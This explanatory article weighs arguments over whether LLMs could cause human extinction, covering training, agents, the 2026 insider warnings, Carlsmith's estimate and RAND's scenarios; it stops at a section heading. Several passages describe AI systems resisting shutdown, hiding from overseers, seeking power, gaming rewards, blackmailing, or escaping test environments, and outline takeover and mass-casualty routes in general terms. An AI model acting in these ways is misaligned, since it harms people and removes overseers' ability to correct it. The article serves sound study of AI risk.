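# Whether Large Language Models Could Cause Human Extinction

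## What the question means

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to produce language one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Since 2023, some researchers who build these systems have said publicly that they believe future versions could kill every human being. Other researchers and commentators think this fear comes from mistaking a text generator for a general intelligence, or that people using AI to do harm are a bigger danger than AI itself.

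Whether LLMs could cause human extinction depends on whether a system is able to do it, whether the system or its users try, and whether an attempt leaves any survivors. A capable system might never try, and an attempt might fail or kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone. In much of the public debate, people confuse these questions, and they often treat the chatbot of 2023 and the software of 2026 as the same kind of thing.

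### From next-word prediction to agents

An LLM is a neural network that reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next in a given text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the computed probabilities at each position in existing text with the token that actually followed.

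Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the" and, for simplicity, that only three tokens could come next. The figures are invented.

| Candidate token | Probability | Loss if this token really comes next |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| table | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| roof | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The loss, or penalty for a poor prediction, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. If the next token is "stove", the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. It pushes each candidate's score in proportion to the error in its probability, so "stove" gets an upward push of 0.40 (the gap between 0.60 and certainty), while "table" and "roof" get downward pushes of 0.30 and 0.10. After some repetitions, the network might give "stove" a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.22. Pretraining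 repeats this process over trillions of tokens of text, including chemistry papers, computer code and arguments.

This training produces a network that continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of helpful answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For example, the model might write eight attempts at a programming problem that has automatic tests, and two might pass. If each pass earns 1 and each failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common scheme then makes the tokens of the two passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (their reward minus the average), and the tokens of the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. A solution earns its reward by passing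 the tests, so it doesn't have to resemble anything in existing documents. RL can also use human judgements as the reward, which is how chatbots got much of their manner.

Developers increasingly use "post-training", the work done after pretraining, to make models more capable, according to an international scientific review summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

An LLM can act through ordinary software. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an LLM-powered agent as a conventional program that repeats three steps. It sends the LLM a prompt that gives the goal and the current situation and requests the next action. It then carries out the action described in the reply and updates its record of the situation. If the goal is to repair a faulty program, the first reply may be a command to open a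 file, the second an edit, and the third a command to run the tests. If the LLM replies with a command to delete a database, the agent will delete the database unless the surrounding program blocks the command.

Millions of software developers use agents of this kind every day, and Newport does not think those are about to go rogue. He worries about agents that have hacking tools and an LLM without its usual refusals, and that run for days unsupervised with few checks on what they execute.

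An AI product of 2026 is usually all of this together: a pretrained network, reshaped by RL, inside a tool loop. "It only predicts the next word" is a description of the first stage. In a narrow sense it stays true, since an agent still emits one token at a time. But after RL the probabilities are no longer a forecast of what a human writer would put next. They also reflect what earned reward. (Whether such training gives a system anything like aims of its own is a separate and harder matter.)

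A chatbot is only one of the interfaces that can be built on an LLM. The blogger Noah Smith overlooked this distinction in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023), where he wrote that LLMs only talk, do so only when a person prompts them, and could not deal with a banking system unless engineers built them for it. Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he would still have been right if he had said "chatbots" instead. He had also overlooked that computer code is a language, and an easier one to learn because a machine can check whether code works. In a footnote, he says that reinforcement learning with automatic checking was probably the most important advance behind the change.

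### Extinction and the words near it

Extinction means the death of every human, so even the worst disasters people usually imagine would fall far short of it. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) thinks that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could repopulate.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It would include a future in which eight billion people live on, fed and housed, but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. A takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control of the world and humans can no longer stop them. A takeover might not lead to extinction, and extinction could happen without one. For example, a person might kill everyone by using AI to design a sufficiently lethal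 set of viruses.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The systems in the review that heise online summarised can excel in complex settings and then fail at counting objects. An AI that outdid every specialist at breaking into computers but miscounted the cups on a table would not be AGI if the definition requires all tasks, but might be if it requires only most. It would be equally dangerous to a power grid in either case. Smith made a related point in 2023 when he compared LLMs to the fake hand in a sleeve. People assume that a fluent talker also has the rest of human intelligence, because these abilities come together in humans, but they need not in machines. He was warning against overrating LLMs, but uneven ability can also lead people to underrate a system because it fails at something easy.

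Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most of the extinction warnings concern superintelligent systems, which do not yet exist.

Writers regularly report estimates for one of these outcomes as estimates for another. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put a risk from AI at 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives this as the chance of human extinction, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the same range as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe. The Axios article sets Hinton's number beside a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but Amodei's estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which could include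 many outcomes short of extinction.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% and thinks that in half of those cases people survive under the control of machines. Her estimate for extinction is then 10%, and a headline that gave it as 20% would double it.

People drop the conditions attached to a forecast in the same way. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making a system pursue what its developers intend), he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. To turn this into a forecast of extinction, a reader has to assume that someone will build superintelligence without better alignment, change "could" to "will", and change "most" to "all".

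The shorthand "p(doom)" makes it easy to confuse different outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hinton has called such numbers wild guesses.

### Weaponisation and loss of control

That second Axios explainer divides the feared paths into weaponisation and loss of control. In weaponisation, people deliberately build, improve or use weapons with the help of AI. In loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct them or shut them down.

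Weaponisation and loss of control differ in whose purpose the killing serves, not in how much of the work the AI does. In Smith's nightmare scenario, as of 2026, a terrorist strips the safeguards from an AI and has it design a hundred viruses, break into automated laboratories and release the viruses. This is weaponisation, even though the AI does nearly everything, because a human wanted the deaths. It would be loss of control if the same AI, set to some harmless task, copied itself to other computers, hid from its overseers and released a virus to keep them from switching it off.

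Some cases can involve both weaponisation and loss of control. For example, a government might release a destructive agent against an enemy and then be unable to call it back. A slower path fits neither category well: institutions hand over one function after another to machines, and humans die out as a side effect that no human or machine intended. The two categories are still worth separating because they call for different evidence. Assessing weaponisation requires knowing how much uplift AI gives, meaning how much better a would-be mass killer does with its help than with other resources. For loss of control, the questions are whether systems depart from their instructions in dangerous ways and whether they could then overcome people trying to stop them.

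Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors faster and faster, is better understood as a way for AI's abilities to grow than as a further route to extinction, though it is often listed as one. It would make either kind of disaster more feasible but would not itself kill anyone.

In early 2026, the scientific consensus was that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, reached this conclusion, according to the Axios explainer. Systems would first have to get much better at long-term planning, concealing what they do and resisting shutdown. Models have advanced considerably since February, so this judgement may no longer hold.

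### The dispute in public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. (Vermeer misdates the statement to 2024.) Very different people could sign the statement because it gives no probability, no date and no account of how the deaths would come about.

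Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later, criticizing its safety culture in a post that drew 6.1 million views. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew more than 100 million views within days.

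Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and adding that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Coxon gave a deadline about four years away but no probability, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036 and covers only extinction. Marks's wording also covers outcomes that people might survive. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models low, as GDN Online reported, and he did not explain how a later system would cause extinction.

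Critics suspected the warning was marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That seems unlikely in Coxon's case, because he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive for people who stayed, though publicly admitting that the company has no plan for its central safety problem would probably not help sell shares. Recent events had also primed people for the warning. Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

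None of this settles whether Coxon and Hubinger are right. Lichtenberg points to what economists call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the 100 million views aren't evidence either way. Although the insiders are guessing, their sincerity carries a little more weight because they see models before the public does.

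The dispute involves three claims that need to be tested separately. The first, asserted by Coxon, Hubinger and the signatories of 2023, is that advanced AI threatens human survival. This claim concerns future systems more than those now on sale.

Another claim is that weaponisation is the most likely route to extinction. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use friendly AI systems to fight a hostile one. He thinks the risk of humans sending AI on destructive missions is much higher. His claim compares two risks, so it could be correct even if both were tiny. It also covers oppression and killing on a scale short of extinction.

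The remaining claim is that next-word prediction is not enough to cause extinction. Smith's 2023 version was about programs that could only talk, and he has since given up much of it. Newport's more current version is about LLM-powered agents, which he doubts can become superintelligent on their own. His *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* argues that making LLMs bigger will not be nearly enough. Yet he also thinks that such agents can do immense harm without superintelligence. If he is right on both counts, the limit on LLMs' abilities is reassuring only if killing everyone takes more ability than they can reach.

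## Theoretical arguments that advanced AI could end humanity

The argument that AI could kill everyone is older than the systems people now worry about. Its main parts were in print by 2012, when language models struggled to finish a paragraph, and its authors had in mind an artificial agent of no particular design. It has four premises:

1. A system could be extremely intelligent and still have goals that are worthless to humans.
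2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might interfere.
3. Developers cannot reliably train a system to have the goals they intend.
4. In a conflict with humanity, a much more capable system would win.

The first two premises apply to any agent with goals, and an LLM may or may not be one. Only the third is directly about how companies build LLMs. The fourth is about a successor that does not yet exist.

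### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent system could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

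The thesis matters because many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that killing everyone is wrong. Franzen, for example, hopes that such an AI would value humanity. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them that way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't make it start trying to win or to reduce poverty.

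Some philosophers object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding means to a given end. But a machine that spots every useful intermediate step and outwits humanity would seem to need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. A machine with that ability might abandon a goal such as counting grains of sand.

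A highly intelligent AI might reconsider a bad goal, but it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and that standard might not be a human one. An AI also needs only to be good at achieving its goals, across enough fields, to be dangerous. The objection that intelligence would lead to better goals is stronger when applied to the systems people actually build, in which high intelligence and decent goals might usually go together. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible in principle. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't establish how likely a dangerous goal is.

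### Why a harmless goal might lead to harm

The second premise is instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and more still if it has more computers. Even without a survival instinct, it would protect itself and its power supply because it needs both to keep calculating.

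A modest goal would not obviously limit an agent's use of resources. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as no other action served its goal better. Humans could be both a threat to the agent and material for it to use. Bostrom notes, however, that an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, and that one facing equally powerful rivals might find that expansion would require too many resources. His argument for unlimited acquisition applies to a superintelligence with no serious opposition.

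The argument is weakest where it moves from claiming that power would be useful to an AI to claiming that the AI would pursue it. Money would help the philosopher David Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the extinction argument must show that many agents would pursue power even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a very strong claim. Showing that power would be useful to them is much easier but far from sufficient.

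Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the premise mathematically in 2021. They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Thorstad gives their definition of the power that an agent has in state s, which is roughly:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. So an agent has a lot of power in a state if it could do well from there whatever its goal is. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense, states with more options give at least as much power as states with fewer options for most goals.

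A simple hypothetical example shows why this would make agents avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and A or B does in the other four. An agent that gives enough weight to future rewards will therefore avoid shutdown under four of the six possible goals.

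Thorstad answers with what he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, ten goals out of twelve have their highest reward in Dreamland. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to disable themselves. A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the number of states was not a good guide to its behaviour in the original argument either.

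This criticism seems right. Counting possible goals reveals little about a real system, because training does not pick goals at random. An agent can also avoid shutdown without trying to disempower anyone. The risk therefore depends heavily on which goals training produces.

### Goals that training gets wrong

One of the two main ways training can fail to produce the intended behavior is that the reward measures the wrong thing. In an example that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on its end instead.

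A system can also learn a goal that works in its training environment but fails elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may struggle to detect such errors because they can't easily read a network's goals from its weights, and a system with a sufficiently bad goal would have a reason to hide it.

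This premise already applies to LLMs, since reinforcement learning rewards measurable stand-ins, such as passing tests, for what developers want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but thinks the argument requires extreme misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, for example, would be misaligned but would not kill anyone. He also thinks that the known examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that LLMs understand what people mean much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

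The answer shows that the model knew what people would object to. But a model can know this without being guided by it, and the extinction argument does not depend on a superintelligence misunderstanding people. Carlsmith's chess program could learn exactly what humans mean by "good" and still try to lose. A better test is whether a model takes a forbidden shortcut that would work while it is carrying out a task, and no theory can settle that in advance. Thorstad is right, however, that the imprecision of training does not show that it will go wrong badly enough to kill anyone.

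### The frame problem

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that no real system could combine a single overriding goal with an intelligence flexible enough to take over the world. His reason is the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter to a decision. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could unfold in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

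Living things cope by ignoring nearly everything, and their values determine what they notice. An animal that tastes something bitter spits it out without working out every consequence of swallowing it. Heylighen argues that LLMs absorbed a similar filter from human writing, and that orthogonality does not apply to them because they acquired their knowledge and values together. If a developer forced a system to care only about paperclips, it would lose this filter. To remove every obstacle to its factory, it would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and burrowing rodents as well as every human being. Fixing one problem could also worsen another, as when replacing wood with metal to stop termites leads to more rust.

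The arithmetic is correct, but the argument would also rule out existing chess programs, which pursue a single goal and beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games. They search a tiny fraction of the possibilities and estimate which positions look promising. A system trying to take over would need to plan better than the people opposing it, who can't list every obstacle either. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that a dangerous system would maximise anything.

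An AI that can judge what is relevant to a goal may still pursue that goal by harmful means. Heylighen himself gives the example of an AI that tries to save its user from being fired by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks guardrails (training that makes a model refuse unethical steps) can prevent this, but blackmail is still a harmful means to an innocent end, chosen here by the kind of system that is supposed to have absorbed human values. His argument is much stronger against the paperclip maximiser, which does seem unlikely to come from training on human text.

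### Whether the more capable side would win

The fourth premise starts from a comparison between humans and other animals. Carlsmith attributes Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider to people's ability to plan, learn and cooperate. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers don't have these limits, so artificial systems could eventually be far better at planning, learning and cooperating. Humanity's fate might one day depend on machines, much as the fate of chimpanzees now largely depends on humans.

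He finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas humans can shape the systems they build.

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is far more confident. In Heylighen's summary of their reasoning, convergent goals would make people obstacles to a superhuman AI, and its superior power would let it remove them. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) explains why he expects the AI to win. He believes that the main thing an attacker lacks is good enough thinking. With an internet connection, a system could get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work, including laboratory work, without meeting them. He also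 expects abilities to come in jumps, and he illustrates this by saying that he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing but doubted that abilities always improve in sudden jumps. The first aeroplanes, for example, flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years before any could cross the Atlantic. He also said that takeover scenarios are harder to construct without exotic technology or unlimited hacking. If a system had to win through persuasion, ordinary business or captured conventional weapons, people would have more chances to notice and resist.

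Heylighen doubts that extra intelligence would bring so much power. Drawing on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, he argues that many practical problems involve uncertainty that no amount of thinking can remove. For example, no system could predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has the data. An AI that rewrote its own code would face the same limit, since thinking alone yields no new facts about the world.

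Uncertainty is a good reason not to imagine a superintelligence as all-knowing. But it also hampers defenders, and it hampers attackers less in some fields than in others. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as coding. Breaking into computers is largely such a problem, unlike running a war or manipulating a government.

### Carlsmith's calculation

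Most versions of the argument don't include a probability estimate. Carlsmith split his into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had come true. His estimate covers events up to 2070. It concerns AI systems, not necessarily LLMs, that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or hacking; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

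| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
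| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, which is not the same as extinction. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the individual steps. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

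What companies now do with LLMs is evidence about the incentives and how hard alignment is. The trillion-dollar damage and the disempowerment would require systems more dangerous than any now in use.

A common objection is that a long chain of conditions covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith agrees that his figure is a lower bound, since it excludes both human misuse of AI and AI systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. If there were three independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires all six conditions, with Soares's view that any one of several could be enough.

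The other complaint is about steps that tend to occur together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and three bad events each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each event has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But if the first event happens, alignment is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second to 82%. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance. The correct probability for all three is about 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% estimate.

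Carlsmith's multiplication is valid because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people may struggle to estimate such probabilities properly. For example, they have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then judge afresh whether people could still stop them. People are also reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total, and ten steps at 90% each give only 35%.

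Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a three-step version, which again gave about 5%. Soares put his own numbers into it (85%, 95% and 95%) and got 77%, which he thought was probably still too low. Both used the same three steps, so the gap comes from disagreements about the world, mainly about how hard alignment is and whether anyone could correct a failure. Other biases push estimates upward. Carlsmith points out that he mostly discusses these questions with people who already worry about them, and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

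### Sudden and gradual takeover

In a sudden takeover, one AI system becomes able to defeat everyone else before they can respond. Theorists call this a decisive strategic advantage, and Soares gives the possibility great weight. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on it, because in his account many systems might seek power in different places. Some might behave well for years because rebelling is not yet worth the risk, then turn on people later, perhaps after other failures have weakened society.

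*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence through the ordinary incentives of firms and governments, even if no AI is hostile. In this scenario, employers replace workers with AI, then let it make more of the decisions. AI produces a growing share of what people read and watch. Governments also come to rely on it, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it, because a firm or country that refused would fall behind.

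In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) finds it plausible that several harms from AI could make one another worse until they amounted to an existential catastrophe, even without a single dominant power, change too fast for people to follow, or agents with insatiable goals. For example, disinformation might destroy trust in health officials while AI makes biological weapons easier to get. Bales argues that this scenario deserves study, but does not claim that it is the most likely future.

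The gradual accounts hardly depend on orthogonality or instrumental convergence, so objections to those ideas do little to weaken them. But these accounts also give less support to the claim that humanity would go extinct, because they need a separate argument for why people without influence would all die.

The main objection to scenarios in which humans gradually lose power is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the loss and none that slows it. Workers and voters would notice they were losing power, and some would organise against it. Just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. This makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but a violent conflict over AI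 would bring its own dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and other technologies did, because organisations take decades to adapt. If they are right, people will have more time to notice and correct failures. That would help a great deal if a system became dangerous only once it was widely used, but less if it was already dangerous inside the company that built it. The gradual version of the argument already assumes slow change, so there the extra time matters only if people use it to resist.

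### The critics of September 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought these arguments to a much larger audience and provoked several replies. Newport doubts that LLM-powered agents can become superintelligent, which challenges the fourth premise. He also questions the financial incentive to develop long-running, unsupervised agents. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing them with almost no loss of expected revenue, since most of what customers want doesn't require them. He guesses that the companies persist because their leaders believe such agents are the best way to reach superintelligence.

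If so, Carlsmith's 80% estimate for strong incentives is too high, at least for commercial incentives. But the danger would not fall by as much, because the companies are building the agents anyway. Carlsmith allowed for this, noting that people might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity.

Newport reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of the two companies' consumer products. A boycott might change what the companies do, but it would not affect whether the premises are true. Marcus's older criticism is more relevant, because if neural networks of this kind lack explicit models of how the world works, as he argued, that would limit how capable LLMs could become.

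Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling societies of people and AI agents, objects to treating "AI" as the hazard. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he defines risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. If an AI helps someone make a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, which someone might have invented a little later without AI. He would therefore like more alarm about weak public health institutions and nuclear weapons.

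He is right that better defences against viruses would help whoever, or whatever, designed them, but a delay could be valuable if it gave people time to build those defences. A weapon is also more dangerous when ten thousand people can make it than when only ten laboratories can, and easy access to expert help could bring about that change. The comparison is even less apt for loss of control. As Carlsmith observes, nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. An AI that sought power could change its plans when people found a defence.

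Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wonders what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Benthall objects that whether machines could dominate people is a question for social scientists, who would study how domination has worked in the past, who would pay to run the machines, and whether people could sabotage the machines' supplies of energy and parts. As long as humans ran the power stations and chip factories, an AI that needed their output would have a strong reason to keep at least some people alive.

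## What it would take to kill everyone

Killing every human is a physical task, and people can study how hard it would be without knowing whether an AI would ever attempt it. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published such a study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. It began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team expected humans to be too adaptable, numerous and scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might obtain.

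One convincing scenario would refute this, so the team looked for one. Vermeer, a physical scientist, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on three dangers that people often call existential: nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. They counted only human extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

### RAND's three scenarios

The team thought nuclear weapons were the least likely of the three to cause extinction. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Some researchers think part of humanity would survive even an asteroid of that size, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes.

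Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help it spread worldwide quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

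Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, even if people had to move to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable, even for isolated groups. An AI would have to produce that much without international monitors noticing and governments closing the factories.

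The RAND researchers called this last scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they did not treat the hypothesis as refuted because they could not see what AI would contribute. The hypothesis barely held up, since by their own account the gases could kill everyone and disease might, and hardly any future danger could meet the standard of being "conclusively" a threat. Examining three scenarios also can't rule out a fourth. The study is more convincing about the obstacles an attacker would face than about the size of the risk.

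### Counting the survivors

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, more than the population of many countries.

| Share of 8.2 billion people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | about 4,900 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity, or all but one person in every 1.64 million.

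These figures are for deaths among the whole population, but a disease can kill only the people it infects. If N is the population, u the share who never catch the disease and f the share of infected people who die, then:

Survivors = N × [u + (1 − u) × (1 − f)]

Suppose the disease kills 99.99% of the people it infects, and one person in a thousand escapes infection. About 9 million people survive, and 8.2 million of them were never infected. Those 8.2 million would survive even if the disease killed everyone it infected. Once a disease is deadly enough, the number of survivors depends almost entirely on how many people it fails to reach. A single island town of 5,000 that closed its harbour in time could be enough to save the species. This is why RAND's researchers think an attacker would have to find and kill isolated communities after the first wave.

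Past epidemics fell far short of killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the influenza of 1918 killed 1–5% of the world's population, and that diseases brought by Europeans killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Engineered diseases are much harder to judge because there is no historical record to test estimates against. He reports that two researchers who studied the question called the chance of extinction from them extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as one in 30 for the coming century.

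Nobody knows the smallest number of people who could recover, either. Biologists call the smallest population that can withstand disasters, inbreeding and bad luck the "minimum viable population", but there is no single figure because luck is part of the definition. In the simplest genetic model, a group of N breeding adults loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation, which is 1% for a group of 50 and 0.01% for 5,000. Small groups are also more vulnerable to chance. If a group's next generation consists of eight children, there is a 1 in 128 chance that they will all be the same sex.

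Five thousand people in one farming valley would therefore have much better prospects than 500 bands of ten that never met. The threshold of a few thousand is a rough guide. The survivors' location and their ability to feed themselves and find one another may matter as much as their number.

### What a nuclear war would leave

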